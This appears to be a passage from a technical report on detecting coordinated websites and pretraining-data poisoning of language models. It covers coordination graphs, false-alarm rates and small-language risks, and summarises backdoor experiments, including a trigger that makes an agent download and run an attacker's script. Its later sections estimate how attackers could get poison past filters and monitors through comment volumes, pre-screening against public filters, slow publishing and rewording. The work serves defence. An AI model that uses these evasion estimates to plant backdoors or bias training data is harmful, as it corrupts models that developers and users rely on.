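Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) identified at least 51 local-looking news sites with a similar template. Six writers from one political news outlet had contributed to most or all of them. A similar template alone is weak evidence of coordination, because popular publishing software gives millions of unrelated sites a similar layout. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Ten of the 37 sites in the NPR investigation had the same description in their code, including a note about what they would cover "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". The operator later replaced it with separate descriptions, but a crawl from early October could still have preserved the original.

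All 37 sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI companies' crawlers and had an llms.txt file, which lists a site's articles in plain text for language models. Most websites have no such file, so finding one on every site in a group is unusual. But publishing software can create the file automatically, and many honest businesses want chatbots to mention them. Identical sitemap settings are also weak evidence of coordination, because they may be the software's defaults.

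On forums and in comment sections, the evidence may come from accounts instead of domains. Fifty accounts created on the same day that all post the same paragraph are suspicious. However, saved pages often omit account creation dates, a news event can bring in many genuine new users, and an attacker can buy old accounts. Bylines give similar clues on news sites. Manach has seen one supposed journalist publish 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same story, and has seen sites create LinkedIn profiles for journalists who do not exist.

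Missing attribution is a reason to look more closely, but a credit also needs checking against the supposed original, because sites can invent credits as easily as omit them. Horne and Adalı found that several conspiracy sites had copied articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT without credit. The D.C. Clothesline, a right-leaning site, carried articles under the names of writers from a site with opposite views, and the researchers suspected that it had added the names without permission.

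The earliest copy may not be the original. The Daily Stormer, an extremist website, published transcripts of Donald Trump's speeches almost a day before mainstream outlets did. Horne and Adalı's program therefore classified the site as a major source for respectable newspapers, although both were quoting Trump. In a web crawl, the apparent order also depends on which site the crawler reached first.

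### Classifiers that use technical evidence

A program can combine many of these signals. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 33 features of a site's domain, security certificate and hosting, using about 550 disinformation sites, 550 genuine news sites and 550 other sites. The classifier was trained to recognise a site's type, not to link sites to one owner.

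The most useful feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune". Time since registration ranked only 21st. Domain features contributed the most, and they are available before a site publishes anything. Certificates helped little overall. Many news companies use one certificate for all their newspapers, but some cheap hosts also put unrelated customers on one. A feature based on Google Analytics codes did not improve the results.

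On the prepared data, the classifier scored a randomly chosen disinformation site higher than a randomly chosen site of another kind 95% of the time. Hounsel and colleagues then ran it for five days on 1,326,151 sites from live feeds. They checked a sample of 100 sites it had labelled as disinformation, and only about five really were.

The main reason for the drop is that disinformation sites made up a third of the training data but only a tiny share of the live feeds. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise dead websites, because all the genuine news sites in the training data were still active, compared with about 34% of the disinformation sites. Hounsel and colleagues still considered the classifier usable, because they could discard its mistakes quickly and the pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported.

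### Building a coordination graph

Studying sites as a group over time can reveal more than examining each one separately. A coordination graph is a network of websites that links two sites if they published similar text at around the same time. Horne and Gruppi built one from articles by 313 genuine local news outlets and from NELA-PS, their collection of 7.9 million articles from 1,093 pink slime sites.

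They turned each article into a list of word weights, which are higher for rare words and for words that the article repeats, then compared the lists by cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B multiplies the two weights for each word and adds up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The score is 1 if the articles use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Unlike MinHash with five-word sequences, this measure ignores word order, so shuffling an article's paragraphs does not lower the score.

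The graph then takes four steps:

1. Compare all the articles in a five-day window, and link two articles if their similarity is above 0.85.
2. Use the publication times to point each link from the earlier article to the later one.
3. Add up the links between articles to get a weighted link between each pair of sites.
4. Look for groups of sites with many links among themselves and few to other sites.

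The pink slime sites formed large, dense groups, while the genuine local outlets shared little with each other. The two sides were connected mainly by Associated Press articles, which appeared on both. The dense groups did not match the named pink slime networks, which fits earlier evidence that the networks are connected behind the scenes.

The pink slime sites published in spikes, as the burst statistics showed. They each published roughly the same number of articles in total, whereas a few of the genuine outlets published far more than the rest. Pink slime articles averaged 134 words, compared with 517 for genuine ones.

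Known networks stand out in Horne and Gruppi's graph, but because they started from a list of known pink slime sites, we can't tell from the graph how well the method would find unknown networks among 40 million hosts.

Density can be measured as the share of possible links that exist. Sixty sites have 60 × 59 / 2, or 1,770, possible pairs. If 1,500 pairs have published similar text, the density is 0.85. But if all 60 sites carry the same press release, every pair is linked and the density is 1. The graph should therefore link two sites only if they share several different texts, and give little weight to any text that thousands of sites carry.

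The largest groups of sites may be innocent. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) used the timing of stories to infer which news sites influenced each other. Although the 40,325 stories it concentrated on came mostly from unreliable or partly reliable sites, the largest group contained 885 relatively mainstream and tabloid sites, and the next largest contained 492 local news sites. A separate group of 338 sites had harmless-sounding names such as southindynews.com, and the study classified 88.2% of them as right-leaning.

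*Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) linked outlets that had shared an identical headline within an hour. Most of the linked outlets belonged to the same brand, such as NBC, or were local outlets passing on national news. Before treating a dense group as a campaign, a developer should check whether its members openly declare a common owner or subscribe to the same news agency.

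### Methods from social networks

Social media companies have long looked for accounts that act together. CopyCatch, which Alex Beutel and colleagues described in 2013, searches for groups of Facebook users who liked the same pages at around the same times. SynchroTrap, introduced with the burst tests, scores each pair of accounts by how many of their actions match in both target and time.

For a web corpus, a developer can replace accounts with websites and likes with published texts. Suppose two unrelated sites each choose 20 of the month's 1,000 syndicated articles at random. On average they will have 20 × 20 / 1,000, or 0.4, articles in common. If they share 15, and publish each one within the same hour, chance is not a believable explanation. A shared subscription could still explain the overlap, so texts that few other sites publish should count for more. Neither method would help much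 against an attacker who used each site only once, because there would be no repeated behaviour to compare.

Researchers now often combine several kinds of connection. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) built five networks of accounts from different kinds of shared behaviour, including whom they retweeted. It kept only the most similar pairs in each network, merged the networks and examined the largest connected groups. A developer could do the same for websites, using shared text, servers, advertising codes, templates and outgoing links. The developer would have to remove weak connections before merging, since one popular hosting company could otherwise join thousands of unrelated sites into one group.

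Accounts can also lead investigators to websites. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified 34 highly coordinated accounts before the 2024 US election. The accounts promoted six imitation news outlets, four of which published identical content. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes a related method that links accounts that share the same web addresses, even across platforms. Linking documents that cite the same pages might also have grouped the Hanover Institute's reports.

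### Why most alarms are false

A good test can produce mostly false alarms if campaigns are rare. The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Suppose a corpus contains 10 million clusters, of which 100 are hostile, and a burst test detects 90% of the hostile clusters while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones:

hostile clusters flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

harmless clusters flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

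The test classifies 99.9% of clusters correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. Checking the alarms at 15 minutes each would take one person about 2,500 hours.

Suppose the developer runs a provenance check on the flagged clusters. It detects 80% of the hostile ones, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the burst test. That leaves 72 hostile clusters and about 100 harmless ones, which a person could review in 43 hours. Used together, the two tests miss 28 campaigns.

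The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A content farm arrives in bursts and also has a single owner, so it is likely to fail both tests. If 20% of the harmless clusters from the burst test also failed the provenance check, the reviewers would face about 2,000 false alarms:

| Tests (illustrative figures) | Hostile clusters flagged | Harmless clusters flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
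|---|---|---|---|
| Burst test alone | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Burst test and independent provenance check | 72 | About 100 | 42% |
| Burst test and provenance check with shared mistakes | 72 | About 2,000 | 3.5% |

A developer can estimate the real overlap by running both tests on clusters with known innocent causes, such as AP stories, press releases and content farms. Adding a test that content farms usually pass would help more than adding more tests of the same kind.

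### What to do with a flagged cluster

Dropping every flagged document is simple but can remove a lot of good text. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic filter on 19 kinds of poisoning attack against models that learn from images and text. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison. The error rate may differ for web text, but at 5.4%, a filter would remove about 170 million harmless pages from the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's training mix.

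Down-weighting keeps the documents but reduces how often the model trains on them. A developer might keep one copy from a cluster and not repeat it later in training. This limits an attacker who depends on volume, although it may do little against a backdoor that needs few documents. Holding a cluster means leaving it out of training until someone has checked it or a later crawl has provided more evidence. For most web pages a delay of a few months does no harm, so holding is a sensible default. News is the main exception, because a model trained without this month's stories will be out of date.

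Human review is the slowest response, but reviewers can use evidence that a program would struggle to interpret. They need to see the earliest copies, the domains' histories and any earlier uses of the text. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) provides an index of 1.36 billion Common Crawl news articles from August 2016 to April 2026, with duplicates kept so that researchers can study syndication. A search for an exact phrase typically takes about six milliseconds, so a reviewer could quickly check whether the printer article began as an agency story. The index covers only sites that the news crawler found through feeds and sitemaps, so an empty result would not prove that the text was new.

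Reviewers should judge whether publishers are hiding a connection, and try not to judge their opinions. Ratings of whole outlets are controversial. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) criticised NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings to AI companies, for rating Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Sibarium's outlet, the Washington Free Beacon, is conservative and has a stake in that argument. If reviewers kept a written record of the shared servers, dates and texts, a publisher would at least have something specific to dispute.

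### The risk to small languages

False alarms do the most damage where text is scarce. The training data for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, contains about 397 billion distinct tokens of English and only 10 million of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. A false alarm that removed 1,000 pages of 800 tokens each would delete 0.0002% of the English text or 8% of the Latgalian.

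Small languages are also more likely to trigger an alarm. Infini-News labels only 9,065 articles as Irish over nearly ten years, or about 77 a month, so one new website could easily double the count. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that monthly volumes were far more volatile in small languages than in large ones. The language labels are uncertain too. One program labeled 6,612 articles as Eastern Mari, a language spoken in Russia, while another labeled 66,556. Changing the program could create an apparent tenfold burst even if nobody published anything new.

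Provenance is often harder to establish as well. Infini-News could not assign a country to 41.9% of its domains, mostly outlets with a general ending such as .com and no entry in the reference lists. A small community may also depend on one volunteer who runs several sites from the same server. But exempting small languages would be dangerous, because 1,000 poisoned pages would also make up about 8% of the Latgalian text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's developers repeated that text about 2.3 times during training to compensate for its scarcity, which would repeat the poison too. Each language needs its own baseline, and someone who reads the language should review the cluster before the developer removes anything.

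### Blocking known sources instead

As a simpler defence against propaganda, Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde removed pages from blocklisted domains, including sites that authorities in the EU had banned for spreading propaganda or disinformation. Latvia's media regulator publishes one such list. This method needs no baseline and works against sites that publish at a steady rate, such as those in the Pravda network. It cannot catch domains that nobody has listed yet or copies on respectable sites.

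The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They had a program sort the documents into 200 topics, then removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This deleted about 5% of the Russian documents. It must also have removed honest journalism, history and opposition writing, because the developers chose what to remove by subject, not by accuracy or origin. The benchmarks in the paper measure grammar, comprehension and knowledge, so they do not show whether the filtering made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

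A burst monitor could improve a blocklist by finding new domains for people to investigate. The developer could add a domain once its connection to a campaign was clear, and remove all its pages without discarding every document on the same subject.

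## Attacks that need only a few hundred documents

Burst tests and graphs of connected websites both depend on a campaign publishing enough related documents to stand out. Some backdoors need so few documents that there may never be a burst. The main evidence is the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which is the source of the 250-document figure mentioned earlier.

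### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

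To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

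The threshold may be well below 250 poisoned documents for some models. In Anthropic's graphs of the same runs, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125, and the smallest after 150 or more. Souly and colleagues did not train any models on a total of between 100 and 250.

Souly and colleagues also tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a nonsense phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even when the share of poison varied from 0.1% to 5%. Putting more poisoned samples in each batch of training data made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

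That last result is relevant to a shortcut Anthropic mentions, in which an attacker who can guarantee that one page will enter the corpus simply makes that page longer. One page causes no burst, but a single enormous page might teach a model less than the same text spread over many pages, and pipelines such as Olmo 3's discard very long pages.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faulty code or switch off safety training. The pattern also applies only to backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that damage to a model's general quality grows with the poisoned share of its data.

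Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models through realistic safety training either. In a smaller test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly corrected the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted might not have suitable examples.

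### Documents with almost nothing in common

Each document in the main experiment had its own extract of ordinary text and its own random tokens, so the documents all shared only the trigger. A program that compares five-word sequences would find no match between two of them, because even the sequences containing the trigger differ in their other words. Their Jaccard similarity is zero or very close to it, so looser bands would not help.

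An ordinary filter might still remove these documents. Several hundred random word fragments from many languages would probably fail a test for English. Souly and colleagues added the documents to the training data without filtering them. The German backdoor would be harder to filter because its poisoned samples were normal English texts that changed into German for about 300 tokens, as many bilingual web pages do.

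### A more dangerous backdoor needs more documents

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a planted behaviour that could do real damage, in which the model writes a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands.

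One trigger was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. A language model wrote them on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles, so they would be hard to group by wording.

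The attack worked well with a lot of poison, at 0.1% of the training data or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained such a file path. The rate for single attempts was 50.9%. The rare punctuation was much less effective, at 10.5% for 32 attempts and 1.8% for single attempts.

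With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500, at best it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. The documents' shorter length cannot fully explain these results, because 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. The more complex behaviour and the further training probably both made the attack harder.

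These low-dose results come from single runs and vary widely. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% in the larger one. The results therefore don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this kind of backdoor. When that share was held at 0.1%, however, average success rose with model size. No published experiment appears to have tested a model larger than the 13-billion-parameter one Souly and colleagues used, so any figure for the largest current models is an extrapolation.

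### How many comments put 250 pages in a corpus

An attacker on the open web has to publish far more than 250 documents, because the training pipeline discards most of what it collects. Dividing 250 by the rates that Graf and colleagues measured for the presence of comments, extraction and filtering gives a rough idea of how many:

250 / (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of these attempts would leave no trace, because most pages have no comments. Working backwards through the pipeline, with separate survival rates for each filter, gives these numbers:

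| Stage | Pages |
|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | 190,000 |
| Pages where the attacker posts a comment | 6,300 |
| Poisoned pages after text extraction | 4,500 |
| After rule-based filters | 1,300 |
| After English-language filters | 530 |
| After the quality filter | 250 |

A campaign that leaves very few documents in the finished corpus can therefore still be conspicuous where the attacker posts it. A developer who runs the monitor on freshly extracted text would have 18 times as many poisoned pages to find as one who runs it after filtering. Companies that block spam might be even better placed to detect the campaign. Graf and colleagues found WordPress software on 85% of pages with comments, so a service that checks comments for many WordPress sites could receive thousands of the attacker's posts.

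The estimate of 190,000 pages could be too low. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search about 800,000 pages to post the same number of comments. The crawler also has to return to each page after the comment appears.

An attacker could post far fewer comments by running pages through the filters first and commenting only on those that pass. Anyone can do this for Olmo 3, whose filters are public. Judging by the pass rates given earlier, 5.5% with poison and 7.2% without, about three-quarters of these preselected pages would probably still pass with the comment added. Fewer than 500 comments might then be enough, instead of 6,300, so site owners and spam services would see far fewer of them. This is much harder if the developer keeps its filters secret.

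Improving the comments seems to help less. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page's score.

All of these estimates assume a target of 250 documents, but that figure comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much text. Matching the original amount of text would take 8,400 comments in the corpus, and the attacker would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many in. Nobody has tested whether a backdoor depends on the number of documents or on the amount of text, so the number of comments needed could be close to 250 or many times higher.

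### Changing an opinion

Belief manipulation has no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, a model's preference for the favoured company generally grew with the amount of poison. They wrote 40 short texts for each pair of rival companies and mixed them into the training data at three rates. They did not report how often each text was repeated, but their design allows an estimate. They trained the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the lowest rate:

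- training data: 1.3 billion × 40 = 52 billion tokens
- poison at 0.001%: 520,000 tokens
- texts of about 50 tokens: 10,400
- copies of each of the 40 texts: 260

The last two columns of this table give the change in how often the model preferred the favoured company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model:

| Poison rate | Estimated copies of each text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
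|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 260 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | 2,600 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | 26,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Cutting the poison to a hundredth of its original amount left more than half of the effect in the untuned model. After instruction tuning, the effect was small at every rate. Each score is based on 20 test questions per pair of companies, so differences of two or three points could be chance. When the texts were plain prose without labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model showed no effect after tuning, even at 0.1%.

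It is unclear whether the number of copies or the rate matters more. The 65-million-parameter model saw each text about 130 times at the 0.01% rate, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model saw each text about 140 times at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. This suggests that the number of copies is important, although the two models also differ in size. To reach a rate of 0.001% in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 2 million comments, but about 10,000 might be enough if the number of copies is what matters.

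Competing text also affects the result. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave existing models further training on statements about 52 facts and varied the proportion of false ones. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and exceeded 55% when at least 90% were. The training used only these statements, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a web corpus. With equal exposure, the models' answers shifted more on common facts than on specialised ones, so an obscure subject is not automatically an easier target.

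A monitor that compared passages instead of whole pages could detect the repetition in Graf and colleagues' design. It would find 40 clusters, each with 260 copies of one text on unrelated pages. However, the models also favoured the chosen company on questions that were not in the poison, so they had learned more than the exact sentences. An attacker might therefore get the same result from 10,400 comments that repeat the claim in different words and are not near-duplicates.

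Backdoors can work with fewer documents than claims can, but they are less likely to survive if a developer has a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a trigger followed by gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

### What an attacker gains by publishing slowly

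An attacker who needs only 250 documents has little reason to publish them quickly. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a document's publication date doesn't affect when the model trains on it. The main drawback of publishing slowly is that models trained before the attacker finishes will have only some of the poisoned documents in their training data.

Suppose the attacker spreads the 250 documents evenly over a year, or about 0.7 a day. As the CUSUM example showed, a test that looks for a rise of two documents a day would not add these up. Counting over a whole year works better, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. If the cluster's daily count has variance v, and N extra documents arrive over T days, the excess measured in standard deviations is:

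z = N / √(v × T)

For a cluster that normally receives 2 documents a day, with Poisson arrivals, the yearly total is 730 and its standard deviation is √730, or 27. An excess of 250 is therefore about 9 standard deviations. This table gives the result for shorter periods and for two harder cases:

| Counting period | Extra documents | Mean 2 a day, variance 2 | Mean 2 a day, variance 12 | Mean 50 a day, variance 50 |
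|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 30 days | 21 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 250 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

In the first case, the yearly excess would almost never occur by chance. Under the negative binomial model with a variance of 12, a harmless cluster has about a 0.03% chance of an excess this large. Among 10 million such clusters, that would mean about 2,700 false alarms a year, or seven a day. In the busy cluster, about 3% of harmless years would look just as suspicious.

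These figures assume that the developer knows the normal rate exactly. If the developer estimates it from a single previous year, that year's random variation adds to the uncertainty, and the three yearly results fall to 6.5, 2.7 and 1.3 standard deviations. Genuine growth from 2 reviews a day to 2.7 would produce the same excess as a hidden campaign.

An attacker who publishes slowly evades a monitor that counts over a short period, because very few of the documents fall within it. A year-long count can catch this attacker in a cluster that normally gets few documents, but it fails when 250 documents are few compared with the cluster's normal variation, or when the monitor cannot group them. An attacker would do best to write about a busy subject and avoid repeating any text. Publishing slowly does little to hide 250 copies of a new article, because the copies form their own cluster, where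 the normal rate is zero.

### Counting new phrases

The documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment would not form a cluster, but they all contained the trigger. A developer could therefore look for phrases that were absent from earlier crawls but now appear on hundreds of unrelated pages. Publishing the documents slowly would not defeat this method if the monitor kept a running count for each phrase.

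Looking up phrases in a whole corpus is already practical. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of creativity in writing, used the infini-gram tool to count phrases in the training data of earlier Olmo models. But someone has to choose a phrase before the tool can look it up. To find an unknown trigger, the monitor would have to list every new phrase and flag the suspicious ones.

The web produces far too many new phrases for people to check. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared ordinary human text with a training set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and found that 6% of word pairs and 31% of three-word sequences were new. With a larger reference collection, fewer short phrases are new, but most longer ones still are. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), 93% of the ten-token sequences in text written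 by language models did not occur in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte training corpus. The share was even higher in recent human writing.

If only one three-word sequence in a thousand is new, and each of the 0.7 billion new addresses in the August 2026 crawl holds 500 words, the monitor would still find about 350 million occurrences of new sequences in that crawl. Most would appear only once, so the monitor could ignore any phrase found on fewer than, say, 100 domains. The remaining phrases would include the names of new products, films, politicians and storms, as well as software versions, advertising slogans and the date "8 August 2026". Nobody appears to have published a count of the phrases that would remain.

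Harmless phrases often have high counts too. According to the Rusty-DAWG study, a 64-token sequence that loads standard Linux libraries occurs 213,000 times in the Pile. Checking for strange-looking text instead of new phrases has a similar problem. Souly and colleagues point out that methods that look for improbable words in a model's input can raise false alarms, because real text is full of oddities.

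A monitor could make the task manageable by counting only certain kinds of text. Hu and colleagues' row of ten rare punctuation marks doesn't occur in normal writing, so a few dozen pages containing it would deserve attention. Their file-path trigger is harder to notice and, as they argue, leaves little for filters to detect, but every poisoned document also contained the command with the attacker's web address. A list of new addresses in download-and-run commands would be much shorter than a list of all new phrases. Most entries would be legitimate installation instructions, which a reviewer could check by looking at the software.

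This approach works only if the developer guesses what kind of text the attacker will repeat. Some backdoors respond to a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model to respond to a chosen prompt that never appeared in its training data, so counting phrases in that data could not reveal the prompt.

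## Poison that is reworded or introduced gradually

A campaign that needs thousands of documents is easier to notice than one that needs 250, but an attacker can still make it harder to detect. Rewording every document removes the shared text used to cluster them. Increasing the volume slowly shifts the monitor's baseline, and publishing through established sites makes the documents' origin look harmless.

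### Same meaning, different words

The sentence "this printer never jams and always prints on time" had a similarity of 0.4 to a copy with one changed word. This version changes nearly all of them:

- paper doesn't get stuck in this machine and every page comes out when you need it

The two sentences share no three-word sequence, so their Jaccard similarity is 0 and no choice of bands can match them. Comparing single words hardly helps, because the sentences share only "this" and "and", 2 of 23 different words, for a score of 0.09. Two unrelated English sentences could easily score as high.

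MinHash still works on lighter edits. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes software for cleaning web text, reports that MinHash caught lightly paraphrased and reordered documents, as expected, since moving a paragraph leaves most of its word sequences intact. MinHash fails when the rewriting is thorough. Rewriting an article that thoroughly used to take a person hours, but a language model can now write 300 versions of a 500-word article in about 200,000 tokens, which is very little for a model. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus of machine translations with a trillion tokens, five million times as many.

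Rewording also helps poisoned documents get past deduplication. Every stage of the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* compares wording rather than meaning. Such a pipeline would remove most of the 300 printer articles if they were near-duplicates, but if they were thorough rewrites, it would keep every one that passed the other filters.

### What else embeddings find

Embeddings can recover much of what MinHash misses. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims, used MinHash to remove near-duplicate claims from its data. MinHash missed pairs that made the same claim in different words, so the project added a second pass that compared embeddings by cosine similarity. The cut-off was 0.70 for removing repeats within the training data and 0.90 for removing claims that resembled the test set. These cut-offs served different aims, and a developer can't infer from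 either where to set a monitor's cut-off.

A poorly chosen embedding filter can miss almost all reworded duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) checked the 100 training documents closest to each test question for any that restated it. Most questions had at least one such duplicate, although duplicates were rare in the corpus as a whole. Published methods for keeping test questions out of training data removed few of these duplicates. One filter, which compared embeddings of computer code with a cut-off of 0.8, removed 0.2% of them.

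A lower cut-off catches more rewrites but also more honest text. An owner who writes that her printer hasn't jammed all year means almost the same thing as the planted sentence. Suppose a loose search groups all pages that praise a printer's reliability, and that 6,000 such pages appear in a normal month. The 300 planted pages raise the total by 5%. The excess in standard deviations depends on how the honest pages arrive:

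- independently: 300 / √6,000 = 3.9
- in clumps, with a variance six times the mean, as in the earlier example: 300 / √36,000 = 1.6

In the second case, about 6% of harmless months would look just as suspicious. When the same 300 pages were near-duplicates, they stood out against a baseline of two or three. Rewording the documents does not change when they arrive, but the developer then has to count them within a much larger group.

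Translations cause a similar problem. *MultiSynt/MT* warns that checks for overlapping text can miss translated test questions. The corpus it describes also contains legitimate translations of the same documents into 36 languages, and a multilingual embedding model would group these as readily as it would group the Pravda network's articles.

To reduce the compute needed to compare meaning, *SemHash-LLM* (2026) proposes discarding most pairs with fast tests and having a language model examine only the borderline ones. *FOLD* (2026), a system for deduplicating corpora that keep growing, also treats comparing meaning as an addition to comparing wording.

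### Filters that look for strange documents

A developer might try to recognise poison by its content, without grouping documents. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this in a setting where a company fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. One contributor submits examples designed to make the finished model reveal other people's questions. With 50 such examples, the share of questions that one model leaked almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

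For the filtering test, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. They tried three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, which learn what most texts look like and score each text by how far it departs from that. Each detector ran on the users' instructions, on the responses, and on both together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. A language model also judged each example's quality and safety. They scored the results with three measures:

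precision = poisoned examples flagged / all examples flagged

recall = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that finds no poison. If precision and recall differ greatly, F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot score well by flagging everything. Flagging 2% of these examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02.

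| Filter and the text it examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, responses | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD, instructions and responses | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE, instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language model as judge, instructions and responses | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK, responses | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The other five settings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best setting missed more than 60% of the poison, and nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. The poisoned examples were ordinary math questions, with nothing harmful or badly written in them, so a detector of unusual text had little to find.

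The test is less informative about monitoring for repetition, because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before they ran the detectors. The poisoned instructions all followed one template, and the precision and recall for DATE suggest that only about five distinct ones were left. A program that counted repeats before this step would have found each of them about 20 times. Removing the duplicates therefore discarded the best evidence of the poisoning, although an attacker could presumably have avoided the repeats by varying the requests.

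Some poison survives much stronger measures. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The experiments used fine-tuning, and in most of them every training example was poisoned. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples, so a few hundred such pages in a web corpus might have no effect.

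The trigger mentioned earlier that never appears in the training data comes from indirect poisoning, in which the target behaviour is absent from the data too. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, achieved this with poisoned texts that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Their purpose was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. They used small models, with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and whoever prepares the texts has to know the target model's architecture and tokenizer. They inserted each text more than once, so a monitor could still have counted identical copies.

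### A baseline that learns from the attacker

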